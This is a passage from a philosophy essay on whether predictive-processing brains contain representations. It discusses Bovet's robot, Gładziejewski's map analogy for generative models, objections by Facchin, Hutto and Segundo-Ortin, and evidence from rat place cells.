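Only the connections between networks learn, and these run from the error neurons of one network to the predicted-state neurons of another. If the image tends to expand when the motors push forward, the neurons for these two events are often active together, and learning strengthens the connection between them. In the motor network, the predicted state drives the motors directly. The robot therefore moves when there is an error somewhere, in the way that would normally remove it.

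Bovet used this design to imitate a female cricket. When she hears a male singing, she turns towards him, and the scene sweeps across her eyes in the opposite direction. This sweep would normally trigger a reflex that turns her back, but she predicts the sweep, which cancels the reflex. Bovet's robot had vision, motors, a battery sensor and a sense that stood in for hearing, with a light in place of the song. During training, its battery level rose whenever it reached the light.

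Bovet then raised the battery level that the network predicted above the actual level, which produced an error. Because high battery readings had gone with strong signals from the light, the error made the network predict strong signals, and then the motor activity and visual sweep that go with approaching. The robot drove to the light. Bovet also added noise to the motors, which made the robot swerve. With the connection between vision and the motors in place, it still drove to the light without trouble. When he removed the connection, the robot couldn't predict the sweep that each swerve caused, so the reflex kept turning it back, and it zigzagged and often failed to arrive.

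Facchin considers whether the network's patterns of activity could be vehicles. They probably resemble many things outside the robot, because structural resemblances are easy to find. But which resemblances the network exploits depends on its function, and the designer of an artificial system decides its function. Bovet assigned his neurons the job of matching things like the brightness of a pixel, and said that his robots had no purpose. So the network exploits only resemblances to its own sensors, which violates the first condition. Saying that the patterns are about the light would violate the second condition instead. Facchin thinks the network can't gain other functions by learning, because functions come from selection between rivals, and this network only strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. If he is right, that also counts against Gärtner and Clowes's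 proposal.

The connections don't qualify as structural representations either. Training adjusts them only to how the robot's own sensors and motors go together. Everything learned is also stored in the same connections, so each one helps to predict many different things, whereas a structural resemblance matches each part of the vehicle with one part of the target. The network as a whole resembles the world only in ways that don't matter to its function.

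Much here depends on what Bovet said his robot was for. If another engineer had built an identical robot to find lights, its function would concern lights, and the same patterns of activity might meet both conditions. Animals are more like the second robot than the first, since their ancestors survived by finding mates and avoiding foxes.

Facchin expects this objection. On his reading, predictive processing gives brains only the task of reducing error. When critics ask why a brain with this task doesn't seek out a dark, silent room, where there is little to mispredict, defenders answer that dark rooms would surprise the animal, not that animals need mates. He adds that the theory treats perceptual illusions as optimal, which would make no sense if the system's job were to get the world right. But illusions could be optimal even if that were its job, just as a goalkeeper can make the best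 possible choice of which way to dive and still let the ball in. Facchin is more convincing when he says that defenders' descriptions of the brain's task rarely mention anything outside the brain.

He doesn't claim to have proved that the result holds for every predictive system, but he does answer the charge that the robot is too simple to matter. Bovet's network also learned to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze, with a reward that wasn't present at the start. It learned which visual sweep goes with the touch of a cue, turned to produce that sweep, and so came upon the reward. Many philosophers think that dealing with something absent requires representing it, but this robot managed with learned links between its senses and its movements.

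The argument also doesn't rule out content altogether. If the predicted image is only about the camera, it can still fail to match what the camera registers, and a representationalist might settle for this limited kind of content. Facchin shows that this is less than defenders of representation want, but only Hutto and Myin's argument, if it works, would show that it isn't content at all.

### Clark's truce

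In *Predicting Peace*, Clark (2015) argues that the two sides should end their dispute over representations, because predictive processing already contains what enactivists ask for. Its internal models are simple, tuned to the animal's needs, and serve to guide action rather than mirror the world. The animal also selects its own sensory input by moving. Clark adds that ordinary language may not be able to express the contents of many of these inner states.

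Clark keeps the models, though, because he doesn't see how to explain the brain's success without them. He says that if we take them away, only a "picture of complex looping dynamics" running through brain, body and world remains, whereas with them we can see how learning from errors uncovers the causes of sensory signals. Van Es could accept that scientists need the model for this explanation but deny that the brain contains it. Clark also says that inner states have content because of how they lock an animal onto features of its world, and Hutto and Myin challenge exactly that step. The truce settles the dispute over content in the representationalists' favor, though it grants enactivists nearly everything they want about action, so it is unlikely to last unless "content" stays undefined.

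Gärtner and Clowes also doubt that much is at stake, but they side more openly with representations. They dispute Hutto's comparison of radical enactivism to the Copernican revolution. Following the philosopher Paul Thagard, they hold that a scientific revolution changes either our view of the underlying mechanism, as when oxygen replaced phlogiston, or a field's method, as when behaviourists gave up introspection. They argue that radical enactivism proposes no new mechanism and is only one of several forms of enactivism. Even if they are right, radical enactivism could still be correct. They add that removing content from predictive processing leaves us with the mathematics of neural networks, which brings us no closer to explaining how an animal deals with its surroundings. That complaint is fair against Hutto's brief sketch but less so against Bruineberg, whose account is almost entirely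 about how animals do this.

### Do the two readings predict anything different?

Downey says that the non-representational reading has "profound empirical consequences". The ones he lists are that scientists should see their work as closer to behaviourism and pay more attention to how biases form in the brain. But these don't extend to the results of a particular experiment he discusses. When each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see one picture and then the other instead of a mixture. Hohwy and colleagues explained this with predictive processing in 2008, and Downey says that we can drop the representations without weakening their explanation. If so, the alternation can't tell us which reading is true.

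Hutto and Myin think the dispute is about more than labels, because if the brain doesn't manipulate information, it may not compute either. But they present this as a consequence for philosophy of mind, and don't name an observation that would distinguish their view from the representational one.

The robot is a good test case because we know how all of it works. Representationalists and enactivists would both predict that it will drive well with the connection between vision and the motors and zigzag without it. Facchin notes that neuroscientists have since found a similar connection in the brains of mammals that lets the animals predict how the scene will sweep past as they move. This discovery supports predictive processing, but Kiefer and Hohwy can treat the connection as part of a model of the world, and Hutto and Myin can treat it as a well-tuned link between moving and seeing.

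## How could a predictive model represent the world by resembling it?

Bovet's robot learned that the scene expands when it drives forward, and it stored this in a connection between two networks. Anyone who calls that connection part of a model has to explain what a model has that a well-tuned connection lacks. The usual answer is that a model shares the structure of the thing it models. According to Artiga (2026), representationalists developed this answer partly in response to opponents who accused their theories of counting too many things as representations. They proposed structural representations, which are internal structures that represent a target because they resemble it and the system uses the resemblance.

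In a 2007 book, the philosopher William Ramsey set cognitive scientists the "job description challenge", which requires anyone who calls an inner state a representation to show that it works as one, by standing in for something else. Ramsey thinks many supposed representations fail. A frog's bug detector responds to a bug and makes the tongue shoot out, but that makes it only a link in a causal chain. Antibodies also respond reliably to infections, and nobody thinks they represent infections. Ramsey often tests a candidate by comparing it with something everyone accepts as a representation, such as a map. *Predictive coding and representationalism* (Gładziejewski, 2015) applies this test to predictive processing and argues that generative models pass.

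### Three towns on a map

Suppose someone sketches a map of three towns, Ashby, Brook and Carr, without bothering about scale.

| Pair of towns | Distance on the ground | Distance on the map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ashby and Brook | 4 km | 1 cm |
| Brook and Carr | 7 km | 3 cm |
| Ashby and Carr | 10 km | 3.5 cm |

On this map, a centimetre covers four kilometres in one place and little more than two in another, so nobody could use it to measure distances. But the distances are in the right order, so someone in Brook can rely on the map to work out which of the other two towns is nearer.

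Gładziejewski uses Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie's definition of structural resemblance, which Facchin quotes in full in *Are generative models structural representations?* (2021). A set V of objects with relations among them structurally resembles a set O with its own relations if we can pair at least some objects in V one-to-one with objects in O, and at least some relations in V one-to-one with relations in O, so that whenever a relation holds among objects in V, the corresponding relation holds among the corresponding objects in O.

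Here V is the three dots, O is the three towns, and the relation is "this pair is closer together than that pair". There are six ways to pair the dots with the towns, but only one preserves the order of the distances. The Ashby dot is the only one in both the closest pair and the farthest pair. If someone rubbed out the names, we could still match each dot to its town, as long as we knew that these were the towns on the map.

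The paired relations can be of different kinds. Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* gives the example of a sea chart on which darker colours mark deeper water. A crease in the chart doesn't spoil the resemblance, because the definition requires only some objects and relations to correspond.

### A generative model as a map

To apply this to the rabbit, we need a physical structure in its brain, because the figures 0.2 and 0.9 are part of a scientist's description. Suppose its brain contains three groups of cells. Group L becomes active when the rabbit expects a loud rustle. Group F drives L strongly and group W drives it weakly, just as foxes usually make loud rustles and the wind usually makes soft ones. W is normally more active than F, just as the wind causes more rustles than foxes do. Activity fades more slowly in F than in W, just as a fox usually stays longer than a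 gust of wind lasts.

Gładziejewski finds three kinds of resemblance between a generative model and the world. The model's structure matches how likely each cause is to produce each signal, how causes change over time, and how common each cause is. He then argues that a generative model meets four conditions that an ordinary map meets.

| Condition | The map | The rabbit's network |
| --- | --- | --- |
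| It resembles its target structurally. | The order of distances on paper matches the order on the ground. | F drives L more than W does, as foxes make more of their rustles loud. |
| It guides action. | A driver chooses a road by it. | The rabbit runs when F is active enough. |
| It can work detached from its target. | She can plan the trip at home. | F can become active when no fox is near. |
| Its user can detect errors in it. | She reaches the river and finds no bridge. | The rabbit sits up, expecting to see a fox, and sees only grass. |

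According to Facchin, Gładziejewski's evidence for detachment is that prediction also seems to be involved in memory and imagination, and that early sensory areas of the cortex take part in imagining. A predictive brain must also work out what it would sense if it made movements it hasn't yet made. When a rabbit predicts how a rustle would sound from the far hedge, that situation doesn't exist, so it can't be causing the prediction. The frog's detector, by contrast, responds only when something triggers it.

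The rabbit detects its error only indirectly, because it can compare its predictions with its sensations but not with the fox. Gładziejewski thinks this is enough. Drivers, too, usually learn that a map is wrong when a trip goes badly.

In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin distinguishes what makes something a representation from what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Gładziejewski's conditions mainly concern the first. Even if the rabbit's network works like a map, we still need a reason to say that F stands for foxes.

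### Does the resemblance make a difference?

A model could resemble its target without the resemblance affecting how well the animal does. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, say that a system exploits a resemblance when the system's success causally depends on how close the resemblance is. They rely on James Woodward's theory of causation, in which, roughly, one thing causes another if changing only the first would, in some circumstances, change the second. So the animal should do better if we make the model more like its target, and worse if we make it less so.

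For example, suppose the rabbit hears one rustle and runs if it thinks a fox is more likely than not. Running from the wind and staying near a fox both count as mistakes. The table shows the mistakes per hundred rustles for two models in two meadows, with the same likelihoods as before.

| | Foxes cause 20 in 100 rustles | Foxes cause 50 in 100 rustles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gives foxes a prior of 0.2 | 20 mistakes | 50 mistakes |
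| The model gives foxes a prior of 0.5 | 26 mistakes | 20 mistakes |

With a prior of 0.2, even a loud rustle raises the estimate only to 0.43, so the rabbit never runs and is wrong whenever there is a fox. With a prior of 0.5, a loud rustle raises it to 0.75, so the rabbit runs from every loud rustle. In the meadow with fewer foxes, it then runs from 24 gusts and stays put for two quiet foxes. In the other meadow, it runs from 15 gusts and stays put for five quiet foxes.

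Each model does better than the other in the meadow it matches, so the rabbit's success depends on the match and not only on what is in its head. This supports Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's claim that the resemblance itself, and not just the physical structure that has it, causes success.

They add that the effect has limits. In the second meadow, raising the prior from 0.3 to 0.5 would not change how the rabbit responds to a single rustle, because it already runs from loud rustles at 0.3. Too close a resemblance can even do harm, since a very detailed model takes more time and energy to use, and a statistical model that fits past data too closely predicts new data badly.

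The main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, whose firing varies with where the rat is. The pattern of which cells tend to fire together matches the distances between places, and rats can find food in a maze without reliable landmarks. Dolega points out in *Moderate Predictive Processing* that a single place cell may be only a detector, but that the cells can still work together as a map. The cells also process information about where the rat will go next, which supports the idea that it uses them to plan.

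A radical enactivist can accept all the figures for the two meadows, because a well-tuned animal also does best in the place it is tuned to. But the resemblance claim is now more specific than "the brain covaries with the world", because it concerns which relations in the brain match which relations outside it, and what would happen if they didn't.

### Resemblance is cheap

The map of Ashby, Brook and Carr also fits any other three places whose distances from one another all differ, such as three trees in a garden. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman, criticizing Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world, showed that if any relation will do, any collection with enough members has the required structure. For example, three identical spoons at equal distances from one another also match the map if we list the three pairs in some order and say that each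 pair "precedes" those below it.

A map with more detail will match fewer things by accident, but it could still match more than one. If a street map of part of Sydney happened to fit part of New York equally well, its structure alone wouldn't make it a map of Sydney rather than New York. Dolega quotes Ramsey's admission that "isomorphisms are cheap" (an isomorphism is an exact match of structure).

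Resemblance is also symmetrical. If a map resembles the country, the country resembles the map, but the country doesn't represent the map. Although everything resembles itself perfectly, hardly anything represents itself. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this kind of objection in the 1960s to the idea that pictures represent things by looking like them.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer these objections by counting a resemblance as representation only if a system can exploit it. Nicholas Shea's version of this idea sets the two requirements that Facchin applied to Bovet's robot. The system must respond to the relations within the vehicle, and what those relations correspond to must matter to the system.

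A driver uses the positions of the dots on her map to choose her route. If a coffee stain on the map happens to have the outline of a lake in Finland, it makes no difference to her route, so the stain doesn't represent the lake. The map may also fit New York, but if she is trying to get across Sydney, only its fit with Sydney matters.

The symmetry disappears as well, because she uses the map to get around the country and normally nobody does the reverse. Someone could walk the streets to find out what a torn-off corner of the map had shown. The streets would then be standing in for the map, which seems acceptable.

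Exploitation deals well with accidental matches but has more trouble with targets that are linked in the animal's life. Suppose weasels also live in the meadow, rustle as foxes do, and are just as dangerous to rabbits. Then F's relations match those among foxes, rustles and the wind, but they match equally well if we replace "fox" with "fox or weasel". Both matches matter to the rabbit, and neither is an accident. We could also pair F with some typical pattern of sound at the ear, as Facchin did with the robot's camera images.

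To choose between these, we have to say more exactly what matters to the rabbit, and the natural way to do that is to ask what the network's function is. Facchin notes that Shea developed the idea within a roughly teleosemantic framework. So the structural theory can't avoid the dispute over the frog and the fly. But it improves the teleosemanticist's position, because it gives the state a structure that can match the world more or less closely, whereas a simple detector is either on or off.

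### What are the parts about?

Kiefer and Hohwy start from Gładziejewski's account and add a theory of what each part of the model means. On Facchin's reading, their model is the whole network of causal relations among patterns of activity in the cortex. One pattern leads to another, much as learning that it is raining leads someone to conclude that the street is wet. This network resembles the causal structure of the world. Kiefer and Hohwy say that the contents of the parts are "in effect determined by their internal functional roles". This is close to functional-role semantics, on which a state gets its content from its place in a system, including what leads to it and what it leads to.

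Facchin thinks this undermines the appeal to resemblance. If the roles fix the contents, the parts would have those contents even if the whole network resembled nothing. The resemblance would then be a by-product, and Kiefer and Hohwy would no longer be defending structural representation. They would answer that the relevant roles mirror the causal structure of the world. Facchin replies that this isn't enough, because theories based on covariance also imply some resemblance between inner states and their causes.

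The three dots suggest a way for the two ideas to work together. The Ashby dot's role within the map is to be at one end of both the shortest gap and the longest. If we know that the map is of Ashby, Brook and Carr, we can work out from this role which town the dot stands for. But we can't work out from the role alone that the map is of these towns and not of three trees. Something else has to fix the target of the whole map, and the obvious candidate is how someone uses it. So Facchin is right that functional roles can't determine content on their own, but the resemblance still contributes to it. Kiefer and Hohwy do hold that the system exploits the resemblance, though this means that the content of the parts depends on more than their internal roles.

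### What does the mathematics fix?

Perhaps the equations of predictive processing could determine what the rabbit's states are about. Wiese (2016), in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, addresses this question using Egan's distinction between mathematical and cognitive contents, though he doesn't adopt her view of content as a theorist's gloss. Mathematical contents are the numbers and other mathematical objects that a theory assigns to physical states, and cognitive contents are the things in the world that the states are about.

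Egan's example is a cash register. When someone buys an apple and a pear for one euro each, the register enters a state for 1 twice and then a state for 2. Those are its mathematical contents. Its cognitive contents are the price of the apple, the price of the pear and the total. The mathematics limits what we can say about the cognitive contents. For example, we can't say that the register works by doubling the price of the first item, although that would give the right total here. But we can't work out from the arithmetic that the first item was an apple.

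Wiese accepts that generative models are structural representations but corrects Gładziejewski on which resemblances the theory requires. On Gładziejewski's account, the brain encodes likelihoods and prior probabilities, but a brain can follow Bayes' rule without encoding any probabilities. The calculation that moved the rabbit's estimate of the rustle's distance from ten metres to eight used only two distances and their precisions, none of which is a probability. So the theory allows but does not require groups of cells whose activity matches how common foxes are.

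The theory needs a way to get from an estimated cause to a predicted signal. For example, as the rabbit's estimate of its distance from a sound's source grows, the loudness it predicts should fall, just as real sounds get fainter with distance. The theory also needs estimates that change over time as the causes do. Wiese thinks these relations are enough for structural resemblance.

Representations that work by resemblance aren't special to predictive processing. Rick Grush had earlier proposed that the brain contains emulators, circuits that behave like some other system. An emulator of the arm gets a copy of each command the brain sends to the muscles and predicts the resulting sensations before they arrive. The same equations describe the emulator and the arm. So if Gładziejewski's argument succeeds, it supports representation in a family of theories, not only in predictive processing.

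Wiese does find limits on content that come from more specific features of predictive processing, such as its account of precision. For example, Hohwy suggests that someone whose brain always treats the senses as noisier than they are will be slow to correct an odd interpretation of events, which may help to explain delusions. From this we can infer something about the kind of state the person is in, but not what the delusion is about, which Hohwy regards as an advantage because delusions vary so much. Wiese concludes that current models can support claims about content that we have made on other grounds, but that we can't derive those claims from the models.

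Dolega raises a more basic doubt about what the higher levels of a generative model represent. He agrees with Gładziejewski that generative models function as representations, and he extends this even to the levels nearest the senses, because they too estimate hidden causes and correct their estimates. But if a state in the third level helps to predict the second, we could say that it stands for foxes or that it stands for something in the second level. The mathematics of some models makes the choice harder, because it gives each level its own Markov blanket.

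A representationalist can reply that every chain of levels ends at the senses, and that a system can predict its sensory signals well only if its states come to match the sources of those signals. Dolega thinks this answer is incomplete, because learning might also produce states that match nothing. Suppose a hawk and a tractor both appear every morning by coincidence, and an animal's model traces them to a single hidden cause. The model will predict well as long as the coincidence lasts, even though there is no such cause for it to represent.

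Defenders of predictive processing answer that animals with badly mistaken models don't live long, and Dolega accepts that such models are probably exceptions. But he argues that we need a way to tell them apart from the rest, and that predictive processing doesn't yet provide one. He recommends "moderation" in claims about representation, meaning that it is too early to say how well the parts of these models correspond to the world.

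### Is there a map in the brain?

In *Are generative models structural representations?*, Facchin argues that Gładziejewski hasn't shown that the resemblance exists in the right place. Gładziejewski reasons that we can write a generative model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which points stand for variables and arrows for the dependence of one variable on another. Such a diagram resembles its target, because each point corresponds to one variable in the world, and two points are connected only if their corresponding variables are.

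Facchin grants that the diagram resembles the world. But the diagram is a mathematical object, and a vehicle has to be physical. The brain can't exploit the diagram's resemblance to the world either, because only physical structures can affect what the brain does next. So Gładziejewski would have to show that something in the cortex has the same structure as the diagram. The rabbit's network met this requirement only because we supposed that groups F, W and L existed.

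Facchin considers several ways to fill the gap. Neuroscientists have matched some of the theory's diagrams to circuits in the cortex, but he says those diagrams show how signals pass through the brain, not how things outside it are arranged. He also finds the same obstacle in artificial neural networks in general as in Bovet's robot. Each connection serves many purposes, so none meets O'Brien and Opie's requirement that it correspond to a single thing in the world.

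We could relax the definition to let one part of a vehicle correspond to several parts of the target. Facchin replies that the map would then be too easy to get right. If one dot stood for both Brook and Carr, a map placing it north of Ashby would be accurate as long as either town was north of Ashby. This would bring back the problem of contents like "fox or weasel".

The argument about connections seems right, but it may look for the structure at too fine a grain. Suppose thousands of shared connections link F, W and L. Activity in F could still raise activity in L more than activity in W does, and this relation can correspond to the fact that foxes' rustles are loud more often than the wind's. The relation is physical, it affects what the rabbit does, and it doesn't require a separate connection for each fact about the meadow. Similarly, a dot on a printed map can stand for a town even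 if it consists of thousands of specks of ink, none of which stands for a town.

This is close to Kiefer and Hohwy's proposal, to which Facchin has two objections. First, he argues that if causal relations between patterns of activity are part of the vehicle, they can't also be inferences, because an inference is something a system does *with* its representations. This matters to Hohwy, who thinks the brain infers, but someone who cared only about representation could give up that claim. Second, if the vehicle is the whole brain and the target is the whole world, the two are always in causal contact, so the vehicle can't work detached from its target.

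A defender could choose a smaller vehicle, such as the circuits that deal with foxes and rustles, which may well be active when no fox is present. But neuroscientists would then have to find these circuits and describe the relations among them, as they have begun to do for place cells. Facchin complains that writers on predictive processing have used "model" for the whole brain, the connections between areas, single levels and even the spinal cord. He also distinguishes being a model from encoding one, just as his computer's hard drive encodes drafts of his essay without being a draft. A brain that only encodes a generative model might not resemble anything. He concludes that identifying generative models with structural representations is unjustified at present, though not necessarily false.

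In his doctoral thesis, *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, Facchin (2021) goes further and claims that even finding the resemblance wouldn't be enough, because some detectors also meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. A thermostat's metal strip, for example, meets the conditions on resemblance and guidance. Its possible bends correspond to possible temperatures, "more bent than" corresponds to "hotter than", and the boiler depends on this match. The strip doesn't work detached from the room or detect its own errors, but Facchin argues that some detectors do both. He concludes that if detectors fail Ramsey's challenge, so do structural representations.

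Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had already replied to a similar argument by Alex Morgan. They say that detectors only react to something outside, whereas a system with a structural representation partly controls the process from within, as a driver does when she looks ahead on the map. The map also shows all its towns at once, whereas the strip has only one bend at a time, and its bends form an order only across different occasions. The rabbit's connections are more like the map, because the links from F and from W are both there whatever the rabbit is hearing. But a momentary pattern of activity in its brain is more like a single bend of the strip. If there is a map in the rabbit, it is probably in the lasting relations between groups of cells, and what the rabbit makes of one rustle is more like a pin marking a place on that map.

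## Does resemblance produce content, or only let an observer find it?

Suppose neuroscientists found the rabbit's map. They could trace the lasting connections between groups of cells, show that these match the relations among foxes, wind and rustles, and show that the rabbit makes more mistakes when they disturb the match. A representationalist would add that the map represents the meadow accurately or inaccurately. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition* (2019), can accept all the findings but not this added claim.

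They think such cases are common. Similarity-based cognition, as they call it, occurs whenever an agent or system uses a likeness between two things to carry out a task. Someone who reads a mercury thermometer does this, because the heights of the mercury come in the same order as the temperatures of the room. A brain might do it too. Following Michael Anderson's idea that the brain uses the same neural structures for many different tasks, they suggest that it can temporarily rearrange those structures to resemble part of whatever the animal is dealing with. So they agree that resemblance can help explain behaviour, but deny that this involves content.

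### From a close match to an accurate one

The argument they attack runs as follows.

1. The physical properties of some structure in the brain make it resemble a target.
2. The structure can resemble the target more closely or less closely.
3. So the structure has accuracy conditions, which are the ways the target must be for the structure to be accurate.
4. Anything with accuracy conditions has content.
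5. So the structure represents the target.

The argument is appealing partly because it might explain how content could affect anything. The shape of a printed word has nothing to do with its meaning, so it is hard to see how the meaning could make a machine behave differently. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto quote Sprevak's remark that if content is "just along for the ride", we have no reason to call a state a representation. O'Brien, who helped write the definition of structural resemblance that Gładziejewski uses, thinks a resemblance theory avoids this problem. In his example, the curve of a thermostat's metal strip resembles the temperature of the room and also switches the boiler. If content consists in resemblance, the content helps switch the boiler.

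But if an electrician connects the strip the wrong way round, the boiler comes on when the room is hot, even though the strip bends exactly as before and the resemblance is intact. Resemblance keeps the room comfortable only if something uses it correctly. Theories on which content depends on how a system uses a state also rely on correct use, so resemblance gives O'Brien, whose own account includes a user, less of an advantage over them than he claims.

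Not everyone who believes in structural representations wants a theory of content from them. Artiga mentions that aim as one motive for the idea but leaves it aside. Those who do want such a theory need step 3, which Segundo-Ortin and Hutto think fails. Two bags of marbles can differ without either misrepresenting the other, and likewise a poor match between a brain and a meadow is an inaccuracy only if one of them is about the other.

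### The tide and the moon

In Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's main example, people use changes in the tide to infer the moon's position. Tides are highest around the new moon and the full moon, so a sailor who has lost track of the date might see an unusually high tide and say that the moon must be new or full. If a storm has pushed the water up the beach, his claim will be false, but nothing in the sea will be. The sea just has a structure that usually matches the moon's, which people with the right habits of measuring and reasoning can use.

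Segundo-Ortin and Hutto allow that a resemblance can "ground" content in the weak sense that it lets someone say something true. They think it is confused to conclude that the resemblance must itself be true or false before anyone can rely on it. An observer who finds a match between a rat's brain and a maze can make true statements about the maze by looking at the brain, just as the sailor can make true statements about the moon.

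This is a good argument against step 3 as it stands. But Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also require the system to exploit the resemblance, and the sea doesn't use its match with the moon for anything. A better test would be an animal that depends on such a match.

Suppose a crab on the same beach has an internal rhythm that rises and falls with the water, and goes into its burrow shortly before high tide. Its safety depends on the rhythm resembling the tide, and the rhythm continues even in a dry tank. If someone moves the crab to a beach where high tide comes three hours later, it goes into its burrow three hours early. We could say that the rhythm is wrong about the tide on this beach, or only that it doesn't match it. We call a fast clock wrong because we use clocks to tell the time, but nothing in the crab reads its rhythm as a person reads a clock.

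Segundo-Ortin and Hutto discuss a similar case from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, in which an agent's internal states change along with its surroundings, and this explains how it copes. They accept the explanation but say we have been given no reason to think that content is involved. They may be right, but the tide example doesn't support them, because nothing in it depends on the match as the crab does. Their only argument against the claim that exploited resemblance is enough for content is again the hard problem, which calls for an explanation but doesn't refute the claim.

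### Lee and the device with the keys

Jonny Lee tried to meet the demand in a 2019 paper. He agrees that covariance doesn't explain content, and distinguishes natural information, which is covariance, from non-natural information. Something carries non-natural information if it stands in for something else and can do so even when it is inaccurate. The sentence "the bridge is standing" carries non-natural information, since someone can write it after the bridge has fallen. Lee thinks that structural representations carry it too.

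As Segundo-Ortin and Hutto point out, he admits that no adequate theory explains how anything comes to carry non-natural information. He defends the concept on the grounds that it is useful. If cognitive science needs it for its explanations, and the hard problem implies that we shouldn't believe in it, he thinks we should doubt "the severity" of the hard problem.

Lee's strongest evidence is error correction. Some systems change their behaviour because an internal structure does not match some feature of the task. Lee says the idea of error helps us understand how such a system works. Error implies accuracy conditions, which imply content.

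Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that a mismatch need not be an error of this kind. They imagine a system with a set of keys, only one of which opens a certain lock. If a key won't turn, the resistance makes the system try others until the lock opens. The system responds to mismatches and corrects for them, but nothing in it represents the lock, or represents a key as having the wrong shape. They think an animal's misalignment with its surroundings can work the same way.

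The example refutes the claim that anything that corrects itself after a mismatch has content. But Lee was talking about a mismatch that involves an internal structure, and the device with the keys has no internal structure that stands in for the lock, since it puts the key in the actual lock.

So we should compare it with a second device, which has its own copy of the lock on a workbench. It tries the keys in the copy and, when one turns, takes only that key to the door. Suppose there are five keys and the fourth opens the door, until a locksmith changes the door's lock so that the second opens it instead.

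| | The lock takes key 4 | The locksmith has changed it to take key 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device that tries the keys in the lock | opens it at the fourth attempt | opens it at the second attempt |
| Device that tries the keys in its copy first | opens it at the first attempt | arrives with key 4 and fails |

The first device gets in either way. The second does better while its copy matches the lock and worse once it doesn't. This is Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test for exploiting a resemblance. We have to mention the copy to explain why the second device arrived with key 4, and the mismatch to explain why it failed. The original example therefore doesn't carry over to a system that checks a model before it acts.

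This doesn't show that the copy has content. One lock can resemble another, well or badly, without being about it. An enactivist could say that the copy is a tool that worked because it had the same shape as the lock in the door, and that it stopped working because the lock changed. But the disagreement is now narrower. Both sides accept that the copy is a stand-in for the lock, that the device's success depends on the two matching, and that they don't match. They disagree about whether that is enough to make the copy false.

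Predictive processing involves a comparison of each kind. When the rabbit's brain compares the signal it predicted with the signal it received, both are present in the brain, and activity in one group of cells could simply cancel activity in another. Like a key fitting a lock, this needs no content. The model that produced the prediction is more like the copy on the workbench, because the rabbit relies on it to deal with foxes that it can't yet see or smell. Representationalists therefore have a better case for the model than for prediction error, even though "error" sounds like a judgement that something is false.

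### Does a rat consult its map?

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's second argument leaves content aside. Some philosophers would be satisfied with representations that have no content. Anne Jacobson, for example, thinks neuroscientists have been talking about these all along. On this approach, a structure in the brain counts as a representation if the brain uses it as people use maps. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that resembling a map isn't enough, since everything resembles everything else in some way. Humans resemble protozoa in having cells. We need evidence that the brain uses the structure as a map, and the best evidence comes from the place cells in the rat's hippocampus.

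Johnson and Redish recorded from these cells in 2007 while rats ran through mazes with T-shaped junctions. Sounds before the last junction indicated which side would provide food, and a rat that chose the wrong side had to run about three metres before it could try again. Trained rats often paused at this junction. While they stood still, the cells for places further along the maze fired in sequences that the researchers called sweeps. The cells fired for one arm and then, separately, for the other, whichever way the rat was facing.

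In 2013 Pfeiffer and Foster recorded 250 place cells in rats searching for food in an arena two metres square, with 36 marked locations. Each rat alternated between finding food at an unpredictable location and returning to a "home" location that changed each day. Just before a rat set off, its place cells fired in a sequence that traced the path it was about to take. These sequences occurred during bursts of activity lasting a tenth to a fifth of a second, which researchers had mostly linked to strengthening memories during sleep.

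Both experiments show that place cells do more than react to where the rat is. This matters to Gładziejewski, who requires that a representation be able to work detached from its target. The experiments also bear on whether the rat exploits a resemblance. Shea suggested in 2014 that the rat's navigation depends on each cell's firing at a particular place, not on any relation between the cells. If so, the rat has a collection of detectors. But a sweep does involve a relation between cells, because they fire in the order of the places along a path. By 2018 Shea thought the evidence suggested that rats use this activity to plan their routes.

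Segundo-Ortin and Hutto think this goes too far. Someone who plans a route on a map considers the possible routes and chooses one. For the rat to do the same, other parts of its brain would have to evaluate the sweeps and use the result to guide its choice. Johnson and Redish made the same point about their own experiment, writing that sweeps alone are "not sufficient for the consideration of future possibilities", which would also require mechanisms for evaluating them and turning them into behaviour. Schmidt and Redish, who commented on the 2013 experiment, said researchers still had to find out how the rat uses the sequences.

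Segundo-Ortin and Hutto prefer Shaun Gallagher's suggestion that the early firing is part of the action itself. This fits Pfeiffer and Foster's rats well, because the sequence runs along the path that the rat then takes, much as a runner's muscles tighten before the start. It fits Johnson and Redish's rats less well, because their cells also fired for an arm that the rat was not about to enter, and it is hard to see how this could be the beginning of a run down the other arm. It looks more as if the rat was comparing its options, but that doesn't establish that anything in its brain did the comparing.

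Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, accept that these mechanisms were not yet fully understood. But they say this is a reason to look for more evidence and doesn't show that rats have no maps. They add that the rat's map is only one of the proposed cases of structural representation. Both points seem right.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto themselves say that if the brain did use these patterns as stand-ins, there would be strong reasons to think they play a representational role, so this part of the dispute is testable. It would help to find that activity elsewhere in the brain reflects how good each arm is during the sweep for that arm, and that disturbing a sweep changes the rat's choice. But these results wouldn't settle the dispute about content. A rat that evaluated its sweeps would be doing what the second device does at its workbench,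 and an enactivist could still deny that either contains anything true or false.

### The Underground map

Lee and Calder also answer the argument about tides. They agree that resemblance isn't sufficient for content, and say that content comes from the part a structure plays in a task. Suppose a system is trying to do something, such as reach a certain place, and its chances of success improve the more closely a component resembles things relevant to the task. If we call the component accurate when it matches its target and inaccurate when it doesn't, we pick out a real relation between the component, the target and the system's success. They say that we explain how tourists get around London with an Underground map in the same way, and that we no more presuppose content in the rat's case than in the tourist's.

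Lee and Calder's conditions, as stated, are too easy to meet. A key's ridges match the inside of a lock, and whether the key opens the door depends on how close the match is, but nobody thinks a key is accurate about a lock. Lee and Calder could reply that the key isn't a stand-in, because it is used on the lock itself, and that they also require a representation to work when its target is absent. The copy on the workbench would then count as a representation, but the key wouldn't. Facchin objects that some detectors meet all of Gładziejewski's conditions. In answer, Lee and Calder are prepared to say either that maps differ from detectors in how rich their structure is, or that those detectors are representations.

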